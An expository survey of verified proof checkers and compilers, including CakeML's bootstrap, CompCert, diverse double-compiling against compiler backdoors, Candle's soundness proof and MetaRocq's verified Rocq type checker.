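The bootstrap was slow at that time. The translator took about nine hours, and in-logic compilation took another 24 to 30. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, have since made the second step much faster:

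| Target | In-logic compilation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x86, 64-bit | about 14.5 hours | about 45 minutes |
| x86, 32-bit | about 7 hours | about 50 minutes |
| Silver | about 8 hours | about 40 minutes |
| Arm, 64-bit | not attempted | about 55 minutes |

The project's full automated test suite, which repeats the bootstrap for each target, used to take two and a half days and now takes less than a day.

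In-logic compilation had been slow because HOL has no basic rule for computing. To add 5, 9 and 1, HOL4 had to find a suitable equation for each small step and apply it using the kernel's rules. Even the number 5 is a nested term, Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)), which encodes its binary digits. Abrahamsson and colleagues added a function to the kernel that converts such a term into a simpler form, computes with the machine's own arithmetic and returns the answer as a theorem.

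Because this makes the kernel larger, Abrahamsson and colleagues developed the function for Candle first. They proved that HOL's ordinary rules could also derive every equation the function returns, much as Davis did for Milawa's faster checkers. They then copied the function to HOL4 with minor changes. HOL4's kernel remains unverified, so trust in its copy of the function depends on how closely that copy matches Candle's.

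### CompCert and diverse double-compiling

CompCert, a verified C compiler, shows that a correctness proof can achieve much without a bootstrap. Its developers wrote it as functions in Rocq and proved there that compilation preserves a program's meaning. Tan and colleagues cite a 2011 study that systematically tested C compilers and found flaws in all of them except the verified part of CompCert. Kanabar (2023) points out in *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics* that users who rely on a verified compiler's guarantees need to trust only a minimal trusted base.

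For CompCert, this trusted base includes the steps that turn its Rocq code into machine code. Rocq's extraction feature translates the verified functions into an OCaml program, which the ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles. CompCert's theorem covers neither step. A Thompson-style backdoor in the OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert's source and corrupt its binary without invalidating any proof about CompCert. Korban's project also uses Rocq but avoids extraction by bootstrapping a small compiler inside the prover, so this gap comes from how CompCert is built, not from Rocq's logic.

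CakeML's theorem makes an exception for running out of memory, while CompCert's doesn't need one because its model of the target machine has unlimited memory. Real programs can still run out, so CakeML's theorem describes the real situation more closely, even though it looks weaker.

Diverse double-compiling, a method that David A. Wheeler developed, looks for Thompson's backdoor without proving anything about the compiler. Suppose someone suspects a compiler's binary, A, but has its source, S. They also need a second, independent compiler, T, for the same language. The test has three steps:

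1. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler, B.
2. Compile S with B. The result is another compiler, C.
3. Compile S with A, and compare the result with both A and C.

B may contain different instructions from A, because T generated them. But if A is clean, A and B both implement the algorithm in S, so they should produce identical output when they compile S. If A contains a backdoor that S lacks, A will insert it again at step 3, and the result will differ from C. The test requires that the compiler always produce the same output from the same input and that T translate S correctly. It fails if T contains a matching backdoor, though an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers.

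Identical files show that the binary corresponds to its source, but a bug or an openly written backdoor in S appears in both builds, so comparing them does not detect it. A correctness proof covers such flaws, because a compiler that added a secret password to the login program would not preserve that program's behaviour. The table compares what each method rules out or detects.

| Threat | CompCert | CakeML compiled in HOL4 | Diverse double-compiling |
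|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or backdoor in the compiler's source | Yes, in the verified part | Yes | No |
| Backdoor in the compiler's binary but not its source | No | Yes, for the bytes in the theorem | Yes, if the second compiler is clean |
| Corrupt assembler or linker | No | No | Only if it affects the builds differently |
| Prover that accepts a false theorem | No | No | Not applicable, as it uses no prover |

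CakeML's protection against Thompson's attack applies only to the bytes in the theorem. Someone who downloads the compiler still has to check that the file contains those bytes, or repeat the bootstrap.

Anyone relying on CakeML's proof also has to trust HOL4, which runs on Poly/ML, an unverified compiler. A backdoor in Poly/ML could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. Compiling HOL4 with CakeML would reduce this dependence, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML did not support enough of ML to run HOL4.

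## Candle: HOL Light verified down to machine code

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) traces it to a 2011 talk about running Milawa on a verified Lisp system, after which Freek Wiedijk asked, "Can you do the same for HOL Light, please?" Candle's main theorem combines the soundness proof for HOL's logic and kernel with the correctness proof for the CakeML compiler.

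People use HOL Light by writing and running new programs in the middle of a session, which neither proof covered. The soundness proof covered only single calls to the kernel's functions, and the compiler proof covered only programs that are complete before they start. OCaml, the language of the original HOL Light, also has features that undermine a proof about the kernel's source. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) names two of them, the alterable strings mentioned earlier and "object magic", which defeats the type system and could let a program pass off ordinary data as a theorem. Moving the kernel to CakeML removes both problems.

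### From an inference rule to machine code

Take the rule TRANS, which derives s = u from s = t and t = u. It passes through several layers on its way to the processor:

1. **The logic.** TRANS is a rule in a formal description of HOL. Kumar and colleagues proved that it preserves truth.
2. **The kernel function.** A HOL4 function compares the two middle terms and returns either a new theorem or an error. Kumar and colleagues proved that if HOL's rules derive both inputs, they also derive the output.
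3. **The CakeML code.** CakeML's translator turns the HOL4 function into a program and proves that the program computes the same results.
4. **The complete prover.** The kernel's code sits between CakeML's standard library and an interactive loop that runs the user's commands.
5. **The machine code.** HOL4 evaluates the compiler on the complete prover, which gives a theorem about specific bytes.

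The third layer needed an extension to the translator. A kernel updates its record of types, constants and axioms with each definition. HOL4 functions cannot change memory, so the kernel functions take this record as an extra input and return a new copy. The extended translator produces CakeML code that updates the record in place.

Abrahamsson first used the verified kernel in a simpler program, a checker for finished proofs. It reads proofs in the OpenTheory format, which HOL provers use to exchange their work, and has a soundness theorem that covers its machine code. The checker can confirm an existing proof but doesn't support developing one interactively.

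### Compiling the user's code as it arrives

A HOL Light user might write a tactic and pass it to a library function that calls it many times. The user's new code and the prover's existing code therefore have to share values and call each other. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues added an operation called Eval to CakeML for this purpose (*Cakes That Bake Cakes*, 2023). Eval lets a running program compile new source code and run the result.

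Candle's interactive loop uses Eval as follows:

1. It parses the user's input and infers the types. If either step fails, it reports an error.
2. It adds code that will display the results and read the next input.
3. It compiles everything to machine code, places that code in memory after the existing program, and jumps to it.
4. It parses the new input and starts again.

Eval complicated the compiler's proof. Each of CakeML's intermediate languages has a definition of what its programs do, but none gave a meaning to machine code that appears during a run. Sewell and colleagues added an oracle, which is a list of the source programs that the user will submit. Each intermediate language has its own version of the list, with the programs translated into that language. When execution reaches new machine code, the definition takes the next program from the list, checks that compiling it gives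 exactly this code, and continues with the program's meaning. The list exists only in the proof. Sewell and colleagues could assume it because a CakeML program's inputs fully determine its behaviour.

For the loop itself, Abrahamsson and colleagues proved only that it never causes a runtime type error, such as trying to take the first element of a number. They did not prove that it parses input or displays results correctly, and users can replace the code for both. Omitting these proofs saved a great deal of work, and soundness does not depend on them. They had to prove the absence of type errors by hand because Eval doesn't fit CakeML's type system, which is also why users cannot call Eval in their own programs.

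### Why user code cannot forge a theorem

Suppose a user wants Candle to accept the false theorem about lift doors. Candle stores a theorem in memory as a record with a list of assumptions and a conclusion, which it builds with a constructor called `Sequent`. A program that could apply `Sequent` to the lift formula could forge the theorem.

LCF-style provers rely on ML's type system to prevent user code from calling this constructor. Abrahamsson and colleagues wanted to prove that the protection works, but CakeML's formal semantics keeps almost no type information while a program runs. They therefore combined type checking with a check on the text of the user's program. They call code safe if it never uses the kernel's constructors to build types, terms or theorems, and never mentions an output channel reserved for the kernel. Safe code may still take a theorem apart or call any kernel function.

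They then defined which values are safe:

- A theorem is safe if HOL's rules derive it from the current definitions and axioms.
- A term is safe if it is well-typed and contains only known constants. A HOL type is safe if it contains only known type operators.
- The kernel's functions are safe, including a function that has received only some of its arguments.
- Any other data, such as a list, is safe if all its parts are safe.

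The kernel's own memory cells are not safe values, because a program that got hold of one could alter the kernel's records.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the run. The invariant is that memory outside the kernel contains only safe values, the kernel's records agree with the HOL4 functions, Eval refuses unsafe code, and every theorem printed so far on the reserved channel is derivable from HOL's rules. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that if safe code starts when the invariant is true, it either runs forever or finishes with the invariant still true. In either case, every theorem it prints on the reserved channel is derivable.

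The argument considers each kind of step that a program can take:

- **Building a list or pair.** The parts are safe, so the whole is safe.
- **Taking a theorem apart.** This gives its assumptions and conclusion, which are well-formed terms. A program cannot reassemble them into a different theorem without the constructor.
- **Reading or writing memory.** This only copies a value that is already safe.
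- **Running new code.** Eval accepts only safe code, so the same argument applies to the new code.
- **Calling a kernel function.** This is the only way to create a new theorem. The proofs about the second and third layers guarantee that the result is safe.

The last case is difficult because the invariant guarantees only that a kernel function's argument is safe. The correctness proof for ASSUME, for example, applies only if the argument is a term, but values that aren't terms, such as the number 7, can also be safe.

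Abrahamsson and colleagues solved this by adding a line to ASSUME that compares the function's argument with one of the possible forms of a term. In the formal semantics, this line would cause a runtime type error if ASSUME were applied to 7. The proof about the interactive loop rules out such errors, so the argument must be a term. The line has no other effect, and the compiler deletes it.

The invariant also has to hold when the session begins. CakeML's standard library runs before the kernel has set up its records, so Abrahamsson and colleagues needed a separate argument for this stage. CakeML numbers data types in the order a program defines them, and the kernel's types don't exist yet when the library runs. Nothing the library creates can therefore carry the number of a kernel type, so no forged theorem can be in memory when the kernel starts.

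### What the final theorem guarantees

Any user can tell Candle to print the text "⊢ False", just as they could type it in a word processor. The soundness theorem therefore covers only the kernel's reserved channel. To use it, the user calls `Kernel.print_thm`, which prints a theorem together with its context, meaning the definitions and axioms it depends on. For the theorem that T (true) holds, the first part of the output is:

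```
(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))
```

Here `nil` means that the theorem has no assumptions. The output then defines T and declares equality, the type bool and the function type. It is hard to read, but it specifies the theorem and its context exactly. A faulty display program could show the user a misleading formula, but it cannot affect this output.

CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the reserved channel goes to standard output by default, where ordinary text also appears. Users can redirect it by editing a C file before building the system. Anyone checking a proof script from an untrusted source should do this, because the script could otherwise print text identical to the kernel's output. They should also read the context, since a script could add a contradictory axiom and then validly derive False from it.

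The end-to-end theorem makes the same assumptions as CakeML's compiler theorem about the processor, the starting state, the operating system and calls to outside code. It also assumes that Candle correctly reads the additional data it loads from the file system.

Under these assumptions, Candle never has a runtime type error, although it may run out of memory and stop. Every message on the reserved channel is the text of a theorem that can be derived by HOL's rules in the printed context.

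Users must also trust the code Candle runs to prepare newly compiled code for execution, because the processor model leaves these steps out. The program may have to get the operating system's permission to execute the memory that holds the new code, and on some processors it must also clear old instructions from a cache. Sewell and colleagues point out that nobody has verified Candle's code for these steps. Eval works only on x86-64 processors under Linux, so Candle does too.

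So far the theorem is about what HOL's rules derive, and it needs no assumption about sets. The soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues then shows that the printed theorems are true, assuming a membership relation that satisfies Zermelo's axioms. If the relation also allows an infinite set, Candle cannot print False in any context that extends HOL Light's three axioms only with definitions. Homeier (2016), in *Set theory axioms*, notes that the project's description of set theory omits two ZFC axioms, regularity and replacement.

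### Which HOL Light proofs run

Candle accepts HOL Light's variant of OCaml syntax, and its interactive proofs look almost the same on screen as in HOL Light. The CakeML project distributes Candle as a copy of Harrison's source files with patches. By 2022, Candle could run most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at startup, and many of the proofs in HOL Light's library and its collection of 100 well-known theorems. Abrahamsson considered the soundness proof complete but did not yet regard Candle as a drop-in replacement for HOL Light, mainly because part of the base library still had to be moved over.

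The obstacles come from differences between OCaml and CakeML. For example, OCaml has one function that compares values of any type and another that turns any value into a number for use in lookup tables. CakeML lacks both, so the developers replaced or removed the code that used them. In 2022 CakeML also lacked records, a way to group named pieces of data, so the developers left out the few files that needed records. They wrote about 250 lines to replace OCaml's text formatting library and 285 to replace its exact arithmetic library. None of this code is in the kernel, so a mistake in it might make a proof fail but could not make a false theorem derivable.

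### A verified function for computation

Some proofs depend on long calculations. A user may have a program that solves a class of problems and a proof that its answers are correct. To use the program in another proof, the user needs a theorem that it returns a particular answer on a particular input. HOL provers can construct this theorem with their ordinary rules, but slowly. Abrahamsson writes that other provers gain speed with insecure methods outside their trusted parts.

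The computation function for Candle's kernel, described earlier as the source of CakeML's faster bootstrap, avoids this choice. Abrahamsson and colleagues began with a version that could only add two numbers. Given the term 3 + 5, it returns the theorem 3 + 5 = 8. To prove this version sound, they showed how HOL's rules could derive the same equation:

1. Replace each binary number by a row of successors, so that 3 becomes succ (succ (succ 0)).
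2. Use the defining equations of addition to show that 3 successors plus 5 successors make 8 successors. The general proof is by induction on the first number.
3. Replace the row of 8 successors by the binary number 8.

Candle never carries out these steps. It doesn't store proofs, so the theorem that a derivation exists is enough.

HOL's kernel starts without a definition of addition, so a user could define "+" to mean multiplication, and 3 + 5 = 8 would then be false. The function therefore requires the user to supply theorems that state the expected equations for "+", such as 0 + n = n, and checks that they have the right form. Since nobody can forge a theorem in Candle, these equations must hold.

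Later versions handle pairs, conditions and recursive functions. The user supplies an equation for each function, again as a theorem. A function that never finishes cannot cause a contradiction, because the kernel returns a theorem only when the calculation ends. For the fourth version, Abrahamsson and colleagues wrote a faster interpreter and proved that it gives the same results as the one it replaced, which let them keep most of the earlier soundness proof.

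They compared this version with computation by ordinary proof steps in three other provers:

| Calculation | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 0.001 s | 127 s | 17.6 s | 2,451 s |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 0.009 s | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
| 1,000 steps of Conway's Game of Life | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

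The Game of Life is a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. Candle ran it about 70 times as fast as HOL4 and more than 1,800 times as fast as HOL Light. The figures for Isabelle/HOL understate the speed its users normally get, because its most popular tools for computation bypass the kernel. Candle's method would appeal to those users because it has been proved correct.

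Candle's soundness proof weakens the usual argument for keeping a kernel as small as possible, which is that small kernels are easier for people to check by reading. Candle's kernel can grow safely as long as somebody extends the proof to the new code.

HOL4's copy of the function differs from Candle's in a few places. HOL4 represents binary numbers with the digits 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, so Abrahamsson and colleagues had to change the conversion code. They also removed a step limit that they had needed only for the verification.

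Candle's own verification now uses this unverified copy. One part of the soundness proof runs CakeML's type inference inside HOL4, which used to take more than two hours. With the copied function, it takes less than a second, after a preparation step of under two minutes. Someone who distrusts the copy could repeat that part of the proof by the old method.

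## Coq in Coq and MetaRocq: a type checker verified up to assumed normalisation

Candle's kernel compares formulas symbol by symbol, ignoring only the names of bound variables, while Rocq's kernel can also compute when it compares them. If a user has proved a fact about 2 + 1 and needs it for 3, a HOL prover needs a derived equation to connect the two, but Rocq's kernel evaluates 2 + 1 directly. This shortens proofs but makes the kernel larger. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) puts Rocq's kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C, many times the size of HOL Light's kernel.

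### Checking a proof by computing

Types in Rocq can contain terms. Suppose the lift manufacturer defines `Doors n` as the type of records that describe one door on each of n floors. A test function has the type `Doors 3 → bool`, and a programmer applies it to a record d of type `Doors (2 + 1)`. The two types look different, so the kernel needs the conversion rule:

If t has type A, and A and B compute to the same result, then t also has type B.

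The kernel computes 2 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the program. Since statements are types too, the same rule lets a proof about 2 + 1 serve as a proof about 3.

This works only if the computation ends. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give two recursive functions that show what can go wrong. One of them, inf, returns 0 for input 0 and succ (inf n) for any other n. A kernel comparing `Doors (inf 1)` with `Doors (inf 2)` would remove one successor from each side forever. The definition also gives inf 1 = succ (inf 1), although no number equals its own successor.

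The second function, boom, takes a number and returns a proof of False. It is defined as boom x = boom x. While the kernel checks the right-hand side, it assumes that boom has the type the user declared, so the types match. If the kernel checked nothing else, boom 0 would be a proof of False.

A theory is strongly normalising if every well-typed term reaches a final form, whatever the order of the steps. Tan and Forster fill in the steps of the earlier argument that this property implies consistency:

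1. Suppose t is a proof of False that uses no assumptions.
2. By strong normalisation, t computes to a final form v.
3. Computation preserves types, so v also has type False.
4. The final form of such a term starts with one of its type's constructors, just as a number starts with 0 or succ. This property is called canonicity.
5. False is a data type with no constructors, so v cannot exist.

The term boom 0 fails at step 2 because it has no final form. Rocq can prove steps 3 to 5 for most of its own theory, but if that theory is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem prevents Rocq from proving step 2 as well.

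### Barras's models

The Coq in Coq project proved normalisation only for the Calculus of Constructions, which has functions, types that depend on terms, and statements about all propositions, but no built-in data types. Bruno Barras later formalised type-checking algorithms for the full Calculus of Inductive Constructions, the theory behind Rocq, assuming that this calculus normalises.

In *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets* (2010), Barras turned to models that, like Harrison's, interpret types as sets and terms as their elements. For the Calculus of Constructions he needed only finite sets, which he represented in Coq as finite trees. A false proposition denotes the empty set ∅, and a true one denotes {∅}, whose single element stands for a proof.

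In this interpretation, "for all x in A, P x" denotes the set of functions that take each x in A to a proof of P x. If every P x is true, the only such function always returns ∅. The usual coding of functions as sets of pairs would make this function {(x, ∅), …}, so the statement would not denote {∅} as required. Barras used a coding by Peter Aczel that represents a function f as the set of pairs (x, y) where y is an element of f(x). Since ∅ has no elements, the function that always returns ∅ is coded as ∅, and the statement denotes {∅}.

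The proposition False is defined as "every proposition holds". It denotes the intersection of all propositions, which is empty because the empty set is one of them. A proof of False would denote an element of this empty set, so False has no proof. Coq accepts this consistency proof without any added axiom.

Rocq also has an infinite series of universes, Type 0, Type 1 and so on, each a member of the next. To model them, Barras assumed an infinite sequence of Grothendieck universes, which are sets closed under the operations of ZF set theory. He thought there was "little hope" of avoiding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals once the theory also had inductive types, which users define by listing constructors. The 2010 model included only one inductive type, the natural numbers. Barras also justified recursion by attaching sizes to types, whereas Rocq inspects the function's text.

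*Sets in types, types in sets* explains why more universes require stronger assumptions. Its two translations, from type theory to set theory and back, relate the number of universes to the number of inaccessible cardinals. According to Sozeau, the best one can hope for is to use a theory with n + 1 universes to prove that a theory with n universes is consistent.

A set model of this kind proves consistency but not normalisation, because it treats 2 + 1 and 3 as the same element and does not record the steps between them. Barras saw the models as a first step towards a normalisation proof. Sozeau reports that Barras later proved normalisation for a large fragment of Coq's theory, relative to a constructive version of ZF with inaccessible cardinals. That fragment is still an idealised theory, and the proof does not cover the OCaml code that people run.

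### A written specification of Rocq

MetaRocq, called MetaCoq before Coq's own change of name, aims to connect the theory to the implementation. It grew out of Template-Coq, a library by Gregory Malecha that represents Coq's terms as data inside Coq. For example, the function that takes a number x and returns it becomes

```
tLambda x (tInd nat) (tRel 0)
```

where `tRel 0` refers to the variable of the nearest enclosing function. One part of MetaRocq also represents these representations as data, which corresponds to the derivability condition P3 described earlier. Its developers hope to use it to prove Löb's theorem in Rocq.

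Verifying Rocq's kernel first required writing down exactly which rules it should follow. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference manual as semi-formal and partial. For some combinations of features, the developers had to reconstruct the rules from the OCaml code.

The result is PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions. "Cumulative" means that a member of one universe also belongs to every higher one, and "polymorphic" means that a definition can work at many universe levels. The rules for typing and computation take about 1,000 lines, which a sceptical reader can study instead of the whole kernel. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) call this moving from a "trusted code base" to a "trusted theory base".

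The developers then proved that PCUIC has the properties a type checker needs.

**Confluence** means that if a term can compute in two different ways, both results can continue to a common term. For example, doubling 1 + 1 gives 4 whether the addition happens before or after the doubling. The proof defines a function ρ that carries out every step available in a term t. Carrying out only some of those steps gives a term that can still reach ρ(t), so any two such partial results can both continue to ρ(t).

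Confluence implies that the function types A → B and A′ → B′ are convertible only if A is convertible to A′ and B to B′. This is called injectivity, and many later proofs depend on it.

Type preservation means that if a term t has type T and computes to u, then u also has type T. This fails in Coq's theory for pattern matching on coinductive types, which describe possibly infinite data such as endless lists, so the theorem excludes that case.

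A term can have several types because of cumulativity, but one of them, its principal type, is the smallest. To check that t has type U, the checker can infer the principal type of t and test whether it is a subtype of U.

### A checker that is sound and complete

To compare two types, MetaRocq's checker computes each one only until its outermost part is visible. If the outermost parts differ, it reports that the types are not convertible. If both are function types, it compares the argument types and then the result types in the same way. The checker is a Rocq function that returns each answer with a proof that the two types are or are not convertible.

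In 2020 Sozeau and colleagues proved this checker sound, meaning that if it accepts t with type T, then t has type T under PCUIC's rules. A checker that rejected every term would also be sound. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) added a proof of completeness, which means that the checker accepts every term the rules allow.

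The 2020 proof assumed strong normalisation, type preservation and several other properties of PCUIC. By 2021 the developers had proved most of these, and strong normalisation was the only remaining axiom. In words, it states:

No infinite sequence of computation steps starts from a well-typed term.

Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the function terminates. The checker's comparison function can run for as long as the terms it compares keep reducing, so proving that it terminates requires the normalisation axiom.

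If the normalisation axiom were false, the correctness proof could not be relied on. Sozeau and colleagues reply that Coq would then have a much more serious problem in its theory than in its type checker. That is fair, but it also means the proof adds no evidence for the theory itself.

The checker's "yes" answers depend less on normalisation than this suggests. Lennon-Bertrand's *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?* shows that injectivity is enough to establish most of the properties one would want from such a checker. Normalisation is needed for termination, but if the checker runs forever on a term, it never accepts that term. In *Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently Typed Core Language*, Liesnikov and Cockx (2025) avoid the axiom by limiting how many steps their checker for part of Agda can take. They prove it sound but not complete, and it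 doesn't check that recursive functions terminate, so it could accept boom.

*Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (2026) makes this approach more practical by proving injectivity with a mathematical model instead of normalisation. The proof has versions in Rocq, Agda and Lean. A checker based on such a result could be proved faithful to its rules without a normalisation axiom, but their consistency would still need a separate argument.

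### The error that completeness exposed

The attempt to prove completeness uncovered an error in Coq's typing rules for `match`, the construct that inspects a value and chooses a case. The soundness proof had not revealed this error.

In a simplified example, a `match` expects a list whose type has universe level 5, and the program supplies an expression of that type. The expression computes to a list whose smallest type has level 3. Cumulativity should allow this list, but Coq required the two levels to be equal. Coq could therefore accept a program and then reject it after one step of computation.

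According to Sozeau, the developers noticed the problem while working out which parts of the rule were inputs to the checker and which were outputs. Coq 8.14 fixed it by storing the expected universe levels in the `match` itself and testing whether the value's type fits. Sozeau and colleagues class the error as incompleteness, since Coq rejected terms it should have accepted.

The error also broke type preservation, one of the properties the 2020 proof had assumed. Experts had considered this property well established, but it was false for Coq's rules as they stood, which is a reason for some caution about the remaining axiom.

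### Recursive functions

Rocq's kernel rejects boom because its guard checker requires each recursive call to use a structurally smaller part of the input. For example, a function on lists may call itself on the rest of the list, but not on the same list. The guard checker is about 1,000 lines of OCaml, and Tan and Forster point out that it has no exact, abstract specification.

Its rules have also changed several times since Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in 1994:

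| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Pierre Boutillier allowed more functions |
| 2014 | Maxime Dénès restricted the rules, which had made it possible to refute the principle that equivalent propositions are equal |
| 2022 | Hugo Herbelin restricted them again, so that every order of computation ends and not just some order |
| 2024 | Herbelin allowed simpler forms of nested recursion |

MetaRocq does not verify the guard checker. Instead, it treats the checker as an oracle, an unspecified function that returns yes or no, and assumes a few facts about it, such as that a function which passes the check still passes after a computation step. The normalisation axiom therefore also depends on the guard checker, and would be false if the checker accepted boom.

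This is a weak point, because guard checkers have had bugs. The announcement of Rocq 9.1 (2025) lists a fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies". The release notes for MetaRocq's *v1.4-9.0.1* include a repair to a proof that had used a hole in Rocq's guard checker, the kind of coincidence that Harrison had thought unlikely.

Tan and Forster have rewritten the guard checker as a Rocq function that follows the OCaml code faithfully, but they have not verified it. They plan to extract a precise guard condition from the code and then prove that a checker accepts only functions that satisfy it.

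### From Rocq to OCaml

MetaRocq's checker is a function inside Rocq. Running it there would be slow and would depend on Rocq's kernel, so the developers extract it to OCaml. Rocq's original extraction feature had no machine-checked proof, and the developers had to change their definitions because the checker it produced did not pass OCaml's type checker.

The first stage of extraction is erasure, which removes types and proofs. Suppose a function for the lift takes a floor number n and a proof that n is not 0, and returns the floor below. The proof ensures that the floor exists but plays no part in the subtraction. Erasure replaces it with a dummy value, □:

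floor_below 3 p becomes floor_below 3 □.

Programs must not use a proof to choose between results, since the proof will be missing when they run. Rocq therefore lets a program inspect a proof only when there is nothing to choose between, as with a proof of an equality.

Sozeau and colleagues proved that if a well-typed program evaluates to a value, its erased version evaluates to a matching value. For example, if the program returns a number, both versions return the same number. MetaRocq's tests run the erasure function on the checker and on erasure itself.

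*Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) extended the proof towards OCaml. OCaml's type system is too weak for some Rocq programs, such as a function that returns a truth value for the input 0 and a number for any other input (Arends, 2025, slides for *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq*). The old extraction switches off OCaml's type checks at certain points to handle such functions. The new one produces code in Malfunction, an untyped language that OCaml's compiler can process and for which Forster and colleagues wrote a formal semantics.

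They proved two main results about programs that use simple data such as numbers, truth values and lists:

- If a Rocq program computes to a final value, the Malfunction program returns the translation of that value.
- Other OCaml code can safely call an extracted function if it supplies arguments of the right types.

The second result does not extend to functions that take other functions as arguments. Arends gives an example of a function that calls its argument f twice and relies on both calls returning the same result, as they always would in Rocq. An OCaml function can return false on the first call and true on the second. The extracted program then tries to call the number 0 as a function and crashes.

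*Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19* limits the guarantee to complete programs without axioms. MetaRocq's checker uses the normalisation axiom, so the guarantee as announced does not directly cover it. Erasure removes the termination argument, which is the only place the axiom appears, but a proof about the extracted checker would still have to account for the axiom.

Several unverified tools also remain between PCUIC and a running checker:

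- An OCaml plugin translates between Rocq's own terms and MetaRocq's representation of them.
- The Malfunction and OCaml compilers produce the machine code, and OCaml's runtime supports it.
- People have to trust the interface files that tell other OCaml code which types the extracted functions have.
- MetaRocq's *rocq verified extraction* lists the translation of coinductive definitions as unverified.
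- MetaRocq's *v1.5 9.1* adds an unverified phase that can, for example, replace Rocq's slow natural numbers with a fast arithmetic library.

The extraction program can extract itself. Forster, Sozeau and colleagues, in *coq verified extraction*, use Coq's old extraction to build an intermediate version, which then produces the final one. Unlike CakeML's bootstrap, these steps run as ordinary programs and do not produce a theorem about specific bytes, so a Thompson-style backdoor in the OCaml compiler could survive them. Sozeau wrote in 2021 that no inconsistency in Coq had been traced to a miscompilation by OCaml, so this risk had been small in practice.

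Another route replaces the final steps with CertiCoq, a verified compiler from Rocq to C, followed by CompCert. This would extend the proofs down to assembly code, though CompCert's own binary still depends on the OCaml compiler.

### The state of the work in 2026

MetaRocq 1.5.1, for Rocq 9.2, dates from June 2026, according to Rocq's package index (2026). The project has grown to about 300,000 lines of Rocq. The table shows how much of the official kernel it covers.

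| Part of Rocq's kernel | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Computing, comparing and inferring types | Verified sound and complete, assuming normalisation |
| Consistency of universe levels | Simple method verified; a faster one verified separately |
| Guard checker | Assumed correct; rewritten in Rocq but not verified |
| η-conversion, which treats f and λx. f x as the same | In progress |
| Types whose proofs all count as equal | In progress |
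| Template polymorphism, an older way to reuse data types at several universe levels | Missing |
| Module system | Outside the checker published in 2024 |
| Fast comparison by virtual machine or compiled code | Missing |

Because of these gaps, the verified checker can recheck some developments but cannot yet replace Rocq's kernel. In 2021 it could check the opening files of a library for homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematics, but not most of Coq's standard library, which relies on η-conversion and template polymorphism. MetaRocq still lists both features as missing from its typing rules. Arends also reports that the verified checker is roughly ten times slower than the official one.

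*Enhancing universe polymorphism for Rocq* (2026) presents the faster method for universe levels. Users usually write `Type` without a number, and the kernel collects constraints such as `u < v`. It must then check that some choice of numbers satisfies them all, because a universe that contained itself would lead to a contradiction. The new algorithm does this in polynomial time, and an experimental branch of Rocq uses it.

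Work on normalisation has advanced mainly for smaller theories. *McTT* proves it for a core type theory. *A Machine-checked Proof of Consistency for Impredicative Pure Type Systems* (2026) covers a family of theories that, like Rocq, allow a proposition to quantify over all propositions. *Contravariant Universe Subtyping, Formalized, Mechanized* (2026) uses Rocq to study a more flexible rule for functions, under which a function that accepts every type in Type 1 could also be used where a function on Type 0 is needed. Barras's set model did not support that rule, because in set theory a function on a larger set is a different object from its restriction to a smaller one.

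*A sound pure type system with ranks as sorts and Type-in-Type* (2026) proves strong normalisation for a theory with an unusual arrangement of universes. The proof came from what the paper calls "the probabilistic machine", apparently a language model. One reason for formalising the proof in Rocq was to check it.

None of these results covers all of Rocq's theory. Tan and Forster propose working towards that in stages. Once the guard condition has a precise definition, they would translate Rocq's theory into one with a simpler guard condition, and prove that Rocq's theory normalises if the simpler one does. Repeating this might eventually lead to a theory whose normalisation Rocq can prove outright, provided that theory has only a limited number of universes.

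## Lean: checkers written in Lean and the proofs about them

MetaRocq's developers assume that Rocq's theory normalises. The same assumption would be false for Lean, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a well-typed proof term, expressible in Lean, whose computation never ends. People who study Lean therefore use set theory to argue that it is consistent. Proving that a checker follows Lean's rules is a separate, unfinished project.

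### How Lean's theory differs from Rocq's

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. In the earlier lift example, Lean's kernel accepts floor_below 3 p and floor_below 3 q as equal without comparing the proofs p and q. Rocq applies this rule only to a special class of propositions.

The rule is convenient for users but complicates verification. MetaRocq can define when two expressions are equal by computation alone, without referring to their types. In Lean, equality depends on whether the expressions are proofs, so the equality rules refer to typing. The typing rules already refer to equality through the conversion rule, so the two sets of rules have to be studied together.

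Lean also has built-in quotient types, which treat related objects as equal. For example, relating whole numbers that differ by a multiple of 12 gives the hours on a clock. A user defines a function on hours by supplying a function f on numbers and a proof that f gives the same result for related numbers. The new function, applied to the hour of a number a, computes to f a. Users could construct everything else about quotients themselves, but the kernel has to provide this computation step.

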